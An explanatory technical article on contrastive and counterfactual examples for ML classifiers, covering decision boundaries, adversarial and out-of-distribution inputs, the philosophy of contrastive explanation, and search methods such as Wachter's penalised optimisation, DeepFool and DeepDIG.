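# Contrastive examples as approximations of a classifier's decision boundary, and their relation to out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

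## Classifiers, decision boundaries and contrastive examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "crow" or "magpie" for a photograph of a bird, or "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. A contrastive example is an input that lies close to a given input but gets a different label from the classifier. Researchers use contrastive examples to explain single decisions and to study where a classifier's label changes. Searching for them can also turn up inputs that fool the classifier or resemble nothing in the real world, so the subject overlaps with research on adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs.

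### Scores and the model boundary

Most classifiers compute a score and then convert it to a label. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) write the score as *h*(*x*), an estimate of the probability that the favourable label is correct for input *x*. The classifier returns the favourable label when *h*(*x*) reaches a threshold *t*.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates this with a lender whose classifier uses only two features, salary and number of pets. The classifier rejects an applicant who earns €28,000 and has one pet, but either a €1,000 raise or two more pets might reverse the decision. A classifier would behave this way if it added the salary in thousands of euros to half the number of pets and accepted scores of at least 29.5, since this applicant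 scores 28.5.

On a chart with salary on one axis and pets on the other, every applicant is a point, and the points that score exactly 29.5 form a straight line. That line is the model boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes. The same definition applies to photographs, which have thousands of features, and to neural networks, whose boundaries are seldom straight. A classifier with many labels computes a score for each and returns the label with the highest. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) call its boundary points flip points and define them as the inputs where two labels have equal scores and no other label scores higher. With only two labels, as in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), both scores at a flip point are exactly one half.

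Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that a continuous model may have no closest contrastive example, because however close an input on the far side is to the boundary, another is closer. A closest boundary point still exists, and in practice a search can stop just past it. The loan classifier does have a closest contrastive example, because a score of exactly 29.5 counts as approval.

### Correct labels and the data distribution

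The classifier's label can be wrong, so judging it requires a second labelling that gives the correct answers. The correct label for a picture of a digit is the digit people read in it, while for a loan it depends on whether the borrower repays. Suppose that applicants repay if and only if they earn €29,000 or more. The true boundary, where the correct label changes, then runs along the €29,000 line. The model boundary slopes across that line because the classifier has wrongly learned to count pets in an applicant's favour.

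The true boundary, where the correct label changes from one class to another, has gaps because some inputs have no correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe correct labelling as an oracle, an idealised function that returns the right label for any input that has one. For other inputs, such as an image that nobody could read as a digit, it returns a "garbage class". Freiesleben adds that experts may disagree about an input.

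The model boundary does not stop there, because the classifier's formula works on any numbers. The classifier scores an applicant with minus one pet, and it approves an applicant with five million pets at any salary. Freiesleben calls the first input meaningless and the second unrealistic, and distinguishes both from inputs that are merely unseen, such as an applicant with a salary of €29,000 and four pets who is not in the training data.

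Neural networks can be very confident about inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common family of networks that divide input space into finitely many regions and compute each score by a linear formula within a region. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. Along almost every such path, one label's score then outgrows all the others, and the network's confidence in that label approaches 100 per cent. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It does show that a network's confidence in a label is not evidence that the input resembles the training data.

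Whether an input resembles the data depends on the data distribution, which is how probable each input is in the setting that the training data represent. The distribution's support is the region where inputs can occur. For the lender, the support contains whole numbers of pets and ordinary salaries. An out-of-distribution input comes from outside this distribution, or from a part of input space that has almost no probability under it.

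Some authors apply the term "out-of-distribution" to whole data sets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out-of-distribution when the joint probabilities of inputs and labels differ from those in training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the term to any single input outside the in-distribution region, which is the sense that matters for contrastive examples. The paper also distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. For a digit classifier, unfamiliar handwriting is an example of covariate shift, and a letter of the alphabet is an example of semantic shift.

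Tramèr and colleagues treat the support of the data as strictly smaller than the region where correct labels exist. People can agree on the label of an input that the data would never contain. For example, an applicant with no salary and sixty pets is far outside the lender's experience, but would still default.

Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for the original input *x*, and let *x′* be a nearby input.

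- *x′* is a contrastive example if *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*). The closest contrastive example is the one at the smallest distance from *x*, under a stated measure of distance.
- *x′* is an adversarial example if, in addition, *f*(*x*) was correct and *f*(*x′*) is wrong. This requires *x′* to have a correct label.
- *x′* is out-of-distribution if the data distribution gives it no probability, or almost none. Neither label matters here.

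Under these definitions, every adversarial example is also a contrastive example, although researchers dispute where to draw the line between the two. Either kind may be out-of-distribution. Contrastive learning is a method of training a network to give related inputs similar internal representations and unrelated inputs different ones, and is a separate concept from contrastive examples.

### The question a contrastive example answers

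The word "contrastive" comes from the philosophy of explanation. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, so "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q, which did not happen, the foil. What counts as an answer depends on the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

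Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies this to a classifier that labels a picture "crow". A system asked for its reasons might point to the beak, feathers, wings and feet, but magpies have these too, so they don't explain why the label was not "magpie". A good answer to that question gives a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring. Miller credits Temple with the philosophical objection that "why P rather than Q?" merely means "why P and not-Q?", which is an ordinary question about two facts together. Lipton replied that answering the second question requires full explanations of both P and not-Q, and the person asking wants neither.

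A contrastive example directly shows a change to an input that would alter the classifier's decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such examples, called counterfactual explanations, to people affected by automated decisions. For instance, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) generated counterfactual explanations for ten people whom a classifier trained on real credit data would have refused. Most of them needed a higher income and a higher age. This is a plausible account of the classifier, but it is not very useful as advice because people can't change their age.

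Closeness matters because it excludes differences that didn't help change the decision. The pet-owning applicant would also be approved with €60,000 and no pets, but that comparison wrongly suggests that the pet counted against the application, when it counted in favour. There may also be more than one close example. An extra €1,000 or two extra pets would each have led to approval, so both correctly explain why the lender's classifier rejected the application.

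The answers are at least true of the classifier. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual explanation describes what a system believes, which "need not reflect reality". The salary answer happens to match the reason people repay, but the pet answer reveals a mistake in the classifier.

### Five results of a search

A search for a contrastive example starts from an input A and changes it step by step. It can end at five kinds of point (B to F below), depending on which boundaries it has crossed and whether it has stayed within the data distribution. All five can occur in the loan example.

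| Point | Salary | Pets | Classifier's label | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the start | €28,000 | 1 | reject | no |
| B | €28,200 | 1 | reject | no |
| C | €28,800 | 1.4 | approve | no such applicant |
| D | €28,000 | 3 | approve | no |
| E | €29,000 | 0 | reject | yes |
| F | €29,000 | 1 | approve | yes |

B crosses neither boundary. The search stopped too early or its distance limit was too small, so it produced no contrastive example.

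C lies outside the data distribution. The classifier approves an applicant with 1.4 pets, but nobody has 1.4 pets, so there is no fact about whether such a person would repay. If the distance measure treats one pet as equal to €1,000, C is also the closest boundary point to A, at 0.89 units compared with 1 unit for F. A search that only minimises distance would therefore choose C.

D crosses only the model boundary. The classifier's answer changes but the correct answer stays the same, so D is an adversarial example. König and colleagues give a more serious case, a model that predicts which hospital visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get a better prediction by hiding a symptom, but is still just as infected. They call a change in the prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real state of affairs "improvement", so D is a case of acceptance without improvement.

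E is the reverse of D, because the correct label has changed but the classifier's label has not. E is therefore not strictly a contrastive example, but a search that edits an input towards another class can easily end there. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks are both too sensitive to changes that should not matter, which leads to D, and too insensitive to changes that should matter, which leads to E.

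Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and insensitive classifiers still labelled it a 3. They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87 per cent of test images if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit, trying to change the digit people saw. The classifier agreed with people on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held, because it only required the classifier to keep its original label, even when the alteration had changed the correct one.

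F crosses both boundaries and stays within the distribution. It is the only one of the five that shows both a real difference between the classes and a change in the classifier's output.

For the same classifier and applicant, small choices in the search can determine which of these it returns. If one pet counts as €100 instead of €1,000 in the distance measure, D becomes much closer to A than F is, even when the search considers only whole numbers of pets.

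The outcome of a search also depends on the classifier, even among classifiers with similar accuracy. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) ran the same limited search on several classifiers, working with the internal representations that pretrained networks compute from their inputs. On handwritten digits, two classifiers whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search changed the label. Gemou and colleagues sorted the results into "supported flips", which end near known examples of the new class, "unsupported flips", which do not, and cases with no flip. Unsupported flips correspond roughly to C. But a supported flip could be D or F, and a search with no flip could have ended at B or E, because the sorting doesn't use the correct label.

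The value of a contrastive example as evidence depends on which of these five results it is, and the classifier's output alone is not enough to determine that. Separating D from F requires knowing the correct label. Recognising C requires knowing what the data look like, which a classifier that has learned only to tell its own classes apart has not learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues against using a classifier's uncertainty to detect strange inputs because uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known labels, not whether the input belongs with the data. The applicant with five million pets is far from the lender's threshold, so a test based on uncertainty would not flag the application as strange.

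## Why inputs near the boundary are used to study a classifier

The loan classifier's boundary is a single equation. Anyone who knows that equation, and knows that the classifier approves applicants above the boundary, can work out its answer for every applicant. For any classifier, the boundary and one label from each region it encloses determine all the other labels. A deep network's boundary is too complicated to write down usefully, so researchers study individual inputs near it, which reveal more about where it lies than distant inputs do. Inputs near the boundary also suit the way people usually explain things, by comparing two similar cases that turned out differently.

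### A boundary too large to map

Networks that use a separate linear formula in each region of input space have boundaries made of flat pieces. A computer could in principle list an equation for every piece, but for networks in actual use the list would be far too long to read. Each internal unit is either on or off for a given input, and each combination of on and off units can have its own region. A network with only 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, although many of them never occur. Wachter and colleagues similarly note that a model's internal state can consist of millions of interlinked variables, which is one of their reasons for offering counterfactual explanations instead.

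Sampling the boundary evenly is also infeasible. In a square, a straight boundary from side to side is a line, and ten points cover it at intervals of a tenth. In a cube, the boundary is a flat sheet, which takes 100 points at the same spacing. Images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each of them a feature, so a flat boundary across the space of possible images would take 10⁷⁸³ points. Nearly all of those images would look like static, so the sample would mostly show how the classifier treats images it will never be given in practice.

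### What a label near the boundary is worth

Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and a classifier gives one label up to an unknown threshold and another above it. Bisection is the quickest way to find the threshold with label queries. If the threshold is 0.62, a query at 0.5 shows that it is higher, a query at 0.75 shows that it is lower, and a query at 0.625 narrows it to between 0.5 and 0.625. Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries its width is 1/1,024, or just under 0.001.

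Random queries need many more labels. With *N* random points, the nearest point on each side of the threshold is on average about 1/*N* away, so the two points confine the threshold to an interval about 2/*N* wide. Narrowing that interval to 0.001 takes about 2,000 points. All but two of their labels are redundant, because the labels of the nearest point on each side determine the rest.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval left by earlier queries, a query at the midpoint has two equally likely answers and supplies one bit of information. A query a tenth of the way along supplies 0.47 bits on average, and a query outside the interval supplies none. Informative inputs are therefore close to where the boundary might still be, and finding them requires an estimate of its location that improves with each answer.

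The support vector machine, a type of classifier from the 1990s, uses the same idea. It separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples on either side. Those nearest examples are called support vectors. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, deleting any training example that isn't a support vector and retraining gives the same boundary.

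In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, often those for which the current model's predictions are least certain. For the threshold problem, *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a binary search that needs only log₂(*m*) + 1 labels to match a method that uses *m* labelled examples, or about 12 labels instead of 2,000.

Bisection needs an input on each side of the boundary to start. If the positive inputs all lie in a short interval somewhere between 0 and 1, the learner first has to find one of them. For a problem of this kind, *Activized Learning* describes a method that uses half of the available labels on random examples and classifies every input as negative if none of those examples is positive.

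### From one dimension to many

Bisection also works on images. Given one image that the classifier labels 3 and another that it labels 5, a program can locate a change of label to within a thousandth of the path between them by querying ten blends of the two. But this finds only one point on a 783-dimensional surface and doesn't show which way the surface runs from there. If the path crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds only one of the crossings, which may not be the closest to either image.

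If the boundary were flat, 784 such points would generally be enough to determine it, which would take about 7,800 queries. This agrees with the theory of learning flat boundaries. For a flat boundary through the centre of a *k*-dimensional ball, the number of chosen queries needed to get all but a fraction ε of inputs right grows as *k* log(1/ε), according to *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The number of random examples needed grows at least as fast as *k*/ε, according to *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012). Ignoring constants, for 784 dimensions and an error of one in a thousand, that is about 7,800 chosen queries against 784,000 random examples.

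Much of this advantage disappears if the boundary does not have to pass through the centre. The boundary may then cut off only a small cap of the ball, and the learner has to find a point in the cap before it can bisect. The number of label queries grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). In many dimensions that exponent is close to 1, so halving the permitted error nearly doubles the number of queries, as it does with random examples. For a curved boundary of unknown shape, no finite number of points is enough.

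The closest contrastive example gives more information about the boundary than a bisection does. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that queries the label of one input and also receives the closest contrastive example to it. One query solves the threshold problem, because the closest contrastive example is the threshold itself. One query is also enough for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so a single pair of inputs gives both its position and its orientation.

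This depends on a guarantee that the example is the closest one, so the learner knows that no nearer input has a different label. Mansouri and colleagues also consider a weaker helper, which may return any contrastive example within a distance that the learner chooses. With this helper, the number of queries for the threshold problem grows as log(1/ε), as it does without contrastive examples.

Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues examine an intermediate case, where the helper's mistakes shrink as the query nears the boundary. For example, the returned example might miss the closest boundary point by at most a quarter of the square of the query's distance from the boundary. If a learner starts half a unit away and queries each returned example in turn, its distance to the boundary falls to at most 1/16 after one query, 1/1,024 after two and about 1/4,000,000 after three. Repeated halving would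 take 21 steps to get that close. A search on a real network may not become more accurate as it nears the boundary. If the mistakes are random and small only on average, the learner usually does very well but occasionally ends up far off.

For some classifiers, knowing that an input is close to the boundary reveals almost nothing about how the classifier assigns labels. Suppose an input is a row of *m* zeros and ones, and its label depends on whether certain unknown positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one of those positions changes the label, so every input is one step from the boundary. The closest contrastive example can differ from the input at the same position every time. Mansouri and colleagues prove that the learner then needs at least *m* − 1 queries, compared with *m* when it receives no contrastive examples.

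### Explaining by contrast

Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) adopts the view that explaining an event means giving a cause of it. But every event has many causes, and most of them explain it poorly. For example, oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. The philosophical argument for contrast starts from this problem.

Lipton's solution is the Difference Condition, which Miller later used as the basis for a formal model of explanation in AI. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's untreated syphilis is a good answer if Jones never had syphilis, but not if he had it too.

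This corrected the philosopher David Lewis, who asked for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained that he once went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice. That invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford.

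Lipton compares this reasoning with a controlled experiment. Ideally, an investigator would compare Smith with himself in a nearby possible world where he stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that world, so the investigator compares him with Jones instead. With a classifier, anyone can make the ideal comparison by changing only one feature of a loan application and running the classifier again. The explanation can also be short, because it can leave out everything the two cases share. This helps with repairs too. Many causes of a car's black smoke also keep the engine running, so asking "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" leads to the fault more directly than listing every cause.

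A contrastive explanation works best when the two cases are alike. Lipton argued that fact and foil should have largely similar histories, because otherwise it is unclear where to begin an answer. Miller notes that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu. This is the philosophical case for choosing an input close to the original. The case is weaker when the two inputs differ in many ways at once, as they may when a contrastive example slightly alters hundreds of pixels in an image. Lipton leaves open how to treat several differences, some of which may have opposing effects. Other philosophers maintain that a contrastive explanation always includes an explanation of the plain fact. If they are right, a contrastive example is only part of an explanation, because it shows a difference that matters without showing how the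 classifier reached its label.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications, adds psychological evidence. People asked to explain an event tend to cite what was unusual about it. They blame the Challenger disaster on faulty seals rather than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch. Studies also found that software users commonly asked "why not?" questions. Some researchers reject the idea that all why-questions are contrastive, and suggest that people ask about plain facts out of curiosity and about contrasts when something surprises them. A rejected loan applicant is probably surprised and asking about a contrast.

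However, psychological findings do not support simply choosing the mathematically closest example. In one experiment that the review describes, people read about a man who came home too late to save his wife, after a stop at a bar and several delays outside his control. When they imagined a different outcome, most changed his decision to stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. Freiesleben cites similar findings that people prefer to imagine changes that are controllable, recent and not too improbable. An ordinary distance between two lists of features does not account for these preferences.

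Wachter and colleagues drew on a different part of philosophy, the theory of knowledge. On one account, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this into a test of what a belief depends on. If a system would not believe *p* if *q* were false, then *q* explains its belief in *p*. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, so the star sign explains the trust even though it has no bearing on whether the person deserves it.

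They also took the idea of the closest possible world from Lewis. Freiesleben explains that, for Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest world where S holds. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from the outcome Q, such as an approved loan, and looks for the closest world where Q holds. Lipton points out that such backward questions are especially vague. Nobody can say, for example, which earlier event would have been different if a runner had lost a race instead of winning it.

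A numerical distance removes the vagueness by selecting one answer, but that answer is only as good as the distance. Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness between worlds, and Lewis admitted that this was the theory's weakness. Lewis also held that close worlds obey the same laws of nature. A distance between two lists of features doesn't require this, so the closest applicant can be one with 1.4 pets. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that giving people several counterfactual explanations, chosen partly for what those people can change, will often be more helpful.

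### Equally accurate classifiers with different boundaries

A classifier's accuracy gives little information about where its boundary lies relative to the data. Gemou and colleagues took representations from eight fixed, pretrained networks (encoders) for images, text or both, including ResNet-50, ViT, BERT and CLIP. They trained a linear classifier (a head) on each encoder's representations. The encoder determines where inputs lie in representation space, and the head determines where flat boundaries pass between them.

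The search starts from an input's representation and aims for the label with the second-highest score. It repeatedly takes a small step that raises that label's score, and pulls the result back if it goes beyond a fixed distance from the start. It stops when the label changes or it runs out of steps. On each dataset, all encoders had the same step size, distance limit and maximum number of steps. For each dataset, the table gives the two encoders with the closest accuracies and the difference between their shares of inputs whose label changed.

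| Dataset | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Gap in changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 53 points |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points |
| MNIST digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 65 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 27 points |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points |

Matching classifiers by their prediction loss, which also takes confidence into account, gave the same pairs and the same gaps.

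These gaps are hard to interpret because each encoder has its own scale. Multiplying an encoder's representations by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would leave every label unchanged but put the boundary ten times further away, so a search with the same distance limit would change far fewer labels. Some of the 65-point gap on MNIST may therefore reflect a difference in scale.

Comparing several heads on the same encoder avoids this problem. Gemou and colleagues retrained the heads, changing only the random starting points. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, but the share of labels the search changed varied by 33 points. This share varied most, by 59 points, for a combination of ViT and RoBERTa on posters and summaries, where accuracy varied by two points. For ViT on chest X-rays, it varied by only 6 points. The researchers also varied the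 penalty on large weights during training, which moved the boundary. The search changed fewer labels when the boundary was further from the data on average, while accuracy hardly changed. An auditor who relies on contrastive examples could therefore reach different conclusions about two versions of a model that perform equally well.

A search can fail even when the boundary is within reach. With a linear head, each step moves in the direction that raises the second label's score fastest, regardless of its effect on the current label's score. The shortest route to the boundary depends on both scores.

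A changed label can also be misleading, because a flat boundary extends indefinitely, including through regions that contain no data. Two inputs can be equally far from the boundary, with many examples of the new class just across from one and none across from the other. Distance to the boundary therefore can't be used to tell which label change the data support. To make this distinction, Gemou and colleagues measured how well the data support a representation by its distance to the twentieth-nearest known example of the new class.

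To test whether support adds anything, the researchers tried to predict the search's results on held-out examples. Accuracy and loss were poor predictors. Distance to the boundary was much better, as expected, because the search must fail whenever the boundary lies beyond its distance limit. Adding support improved the predictions on every dataset. When the researchers compared whole classifiers, though, the share of supported changes closely followed the share of all changes. The split is therefore more useful for judging a single contrastive example than for ranking classifiers.

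In a small demonstration by Gemou and colleagues, the ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped 11.32 units from the nearest examples of a 3. They then added a term that pulls the search towards known examples of the new class. The modified search succeeded and ended 6.06 units away, although some of the improvement may be due to its rescaled step size and distance limit. Both searches changed only the representation, and the final representations may not correspond to any image of a digit.

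## How contrastive examples are found

Most methods for finding a contrastive example change an input and check whether the classifier's label changes too. Some use the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which a score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Others need only the labels. The methods also stop in different places relative to the model boundary, some before reaching it.

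### Trading score against distance

Training a neural network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the network's weights until its outputs are close to the correct ones. Wachter and colleagues reverse this. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input *x′* to make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(*s*(*x′*) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *s*(*x′*) is the classifier's score for *x′*, *t* is a target score, *d* measures the distance from the original input *x*, and λ sets how much missing the target matters relative to distance.

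Suppose a classifier has the score *s*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10 and changes its label where the score is 0. The input (1, 1) scores −3. The score rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), by 5 for each unit of distance, so the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6 units away. The shortest step to it is (0.36, 0.48).

Now let *d* be the squared distance, with a target of 0 and λ = 1. The best step still points along (3, 4). A step of *k* times (3, 4) raises the score by 25*k* and has a squared length of 25*k*², so the search minimises (25*k* − 3)² + 25*k*². The minimum is at *k* = 3/26, which gives a step of about (0.35, 0.46) and a final score of about −0.12. The search stops just short of the boundary, so the label doesn't change.

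Wachter and colleagues therefore repeatedly raise λ and solve the problem again until the score is close enough to the target. In the worked case, the remaining gap is 3/(25λ + 1), which is 0.012 when λ is 10 and 0.0012 when λ is 100. The gap never reaches zero, so if the label has to change, the target should be slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.1, the label changes once λ exceeds 1.2.

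In one example, they trained a network to score people's risk of diabetes from 0 to 1 and searched for changes that would give a score of 0.5. The changes they reported gave 0.51. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.51 is just past the boundary for someone who started below it, but just short of it for someone who started above.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem for every linear score. They multiply the distance by λ instead, so λ has to shrink for the score to approach the target. If **w** is the list of weights and *m* is the gap between the original score and the target, the best step is **w** multiplied by *m*/(‖**w**‖² + λ), where ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**. For the worked case this is again 3/26 times (3, 4), and as λ approaches zero the step becomes the shortest one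 to the boundary.

A neural network's score has no such formula, so the search follows the gradient in small steps, as training does. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues ran each search from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

### Which changes count as small

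The distance measure determines which features change. In the worked case, the shortest step to the boundary under Euclidean distance is (0.36, 0.48), which changes both features. Manhattan distance adds up the changes to each feature, and the shortest step is then (0, 0.75), which changes only the second feature because it has the larger weight. If only the largest single change counts, the shortest step is about (0.43, 0.43).

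Wachter and colleagues tested several measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race (coded as 0 for white and 1 for black). For each of five students, they asked what inputs would have produced an average prediction. The network outputs a number rather than a label, but the search works the same way.

With ordinary squared distance, the search produced a race value of 0.3 for one student and −1 for another. The researchers then ran it separately with race fixed at each of its valid values, 0 and 1, and kept the closer result. The search now mostly changed the grade average, which has a much narrower range than the exam score, so changing it added little to the distance. The results included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4.

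Using Manhattan distance and dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies, gave sensible answers. All five explanations changed the exam score but not the grade average. The explanations for the two black students also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for the three white students don't show that race was irrelevant for them, because each describes only one way to reach the target.

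### Repeating the linear step

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) crosses a curved boundary by repeatedly taking the shortest step to a flat approximation of it. At each point, it treats the score as linear, with the slope it has there, and takes the shortest step to where that linear score would be zero. It then computes the real score and slope at the new point, and repeats until the label changes.

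For example, suppose a classifier gives one label inside an oval and another outside it, with the score 4 − *x*₁² − 4*x*₂². A DeepFool search starts outside the oval at (3, 2), where the score is −21. Its first four steps bring the score to about −5.5, −1.2, −0.1 and −0.0008. The steps get closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool finally multiplies the total change by 1.02 to reach the other side.

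The resulting change is slightly larger than necessary. Before the final multiplication, the search reaches the oval near (1.96, 0.20), 2.08 units from the start, but the closest boundary point is near (1.73, 0.51), 1.96 units away. Each step is the shortest one from the latest point, and the search does not correct for its distance from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the smallest change.

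With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the input's distance to the boundary between its current label and each other label, then moves the input toward the nearest boundary. It estimates each distance by dividing the difference between the two labels' scores by how fast that difference changes with distance. A label that scores slightly below the runner-up can therefore be a better target if the difference between its score and the current label's shrinks faster.

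Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier methods. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount. On a network for handwritten digits, its average change was as large as the image itself, measured by vector length, and DeepFool's was a fifth as large. On GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, the average change was 4.7 per cent of the image for the fast gradient sign method and 0.19 per cent for DeepFool. Part of this difference arises because the researchers gave the one-step method the same step size for all images, large enough to make the network misclassify 90 per cent of them. The other method solves a series of penalised problems much like those of Wachter and colleagues. It found slightly larger changes than DeepFool and took over four seconds per digit, while DeepFool took about a tenth of a second.

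These comparisons show that DeepFool's changes are smaller, but not that they are the smallest possible. Any contrastive example proves that the boundary is at most as far from the input as the example is, and a better search may find a closer point on the boundary. A network can therefore seem more robust than it is because the search was poor.

DeepFool accepts any change of label, whether or not the new label is correct, so Wachter and colleagues regard its results as counterfactual explanations. They object that such methods tend to make small changes to many features, while people find a change to one or two features easier to understand.

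### Using labels alone

Someone who can query a classifier but can't see its gradients can still use bisection. In the worked case, suppose (4, 1) is a real input with the other label. Bisecting the path between (1, 1) and (4, 1) leads to the boundary point (2, 1). This point is 1 unit from (1, 1), while the closest boundary point is only 0.6 away, because the second input fixed the direction of the search.

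Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to a network that classifies images as cats or dogs. They paired a cat photograph with a dog photograph and looked for the blend whose score was closest to 0.5. They argue that lines between real inputs cross the part of the boundary that is close to the data, but the images they found look like a cat and a dog superimposed. Guan and Loew call these images adversarial examples, although such a blend has no obvious correct label for the network to get wrong.

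Retrieving a contrastive example from the training data avoids artificial inputs, which is why Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*. To explain a prediction, they take the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the classifier's prediction. But if the classifier misclassifies that example, it may give both inputs the same label, and the pair then shows no change in the classifier's behaviour. Running the classifier on the retrieved example shows whether this has happened.

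The distance to a retrieved example depends on how densely the data cover the area. If the nearest real input with the other label is (2, 2), it is 1.41 units from (1, 1) and has a score of 4, well past the boundary. Zhu and colleagues found that retrieved examples tend to be closer where the classes overlap, and they recommend counterfactual explanations for inputs in those areas. They recommend giving no explanation where there is too little training data.

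Bisecting the path from (1, 1) to (2, 2) gives a boundary point near (1.43, 1.43). This point is 0.61 units from the start, almost as close as the closest boundary point, but it is not a real case.

### Generating points on the boundary

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted realistic-looking inputs as near to the boundary as possible. They object to using adversarial examples as samples of the boundary because the classifier already gives the new label a higher probability than the old one, which puts these examples close to the boundary but not on it. Guan and Loew's blends can serve as samples of the boundary, although they are called adversarial examples, because their scores are close to 0.5.

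Their method, DeepDIG, has three stages. The first trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on images of one class, such as handwritten 1s. The training penalises both differences between each copy and its original and copies that the classifier does not label 2. Wachter and colleagues make the same compromise, but here the autoencoder learns it once for a whole class of images. The second stage trains another autoencoder to alter those copies slightly so that the classifier labels them 1 again. Each original then has two similar copies on opposite sides of the boundary. The third stage bisects the path between them until the classifier's probabilities for 1 and 2 differ by less than 0.0001.

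Bisection fails if a midpoint gets a third label, which can easily happen with ten classes. Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with bisection between random pairs of training images, and with bisection between each image and its nearest neighbour with the other label. They measured distance using the network's internal representations, and tested two networks on each pair of classes. The table shows the share of bisections that succeeded.

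| Classes | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 and 2 | 99% | 48–79% | 23–86% |
| Trousers and pullovers | 93–99% | 16–31% | 8–33% |
| Cars and birds | 71–74% | 12–14% | 14–38% |

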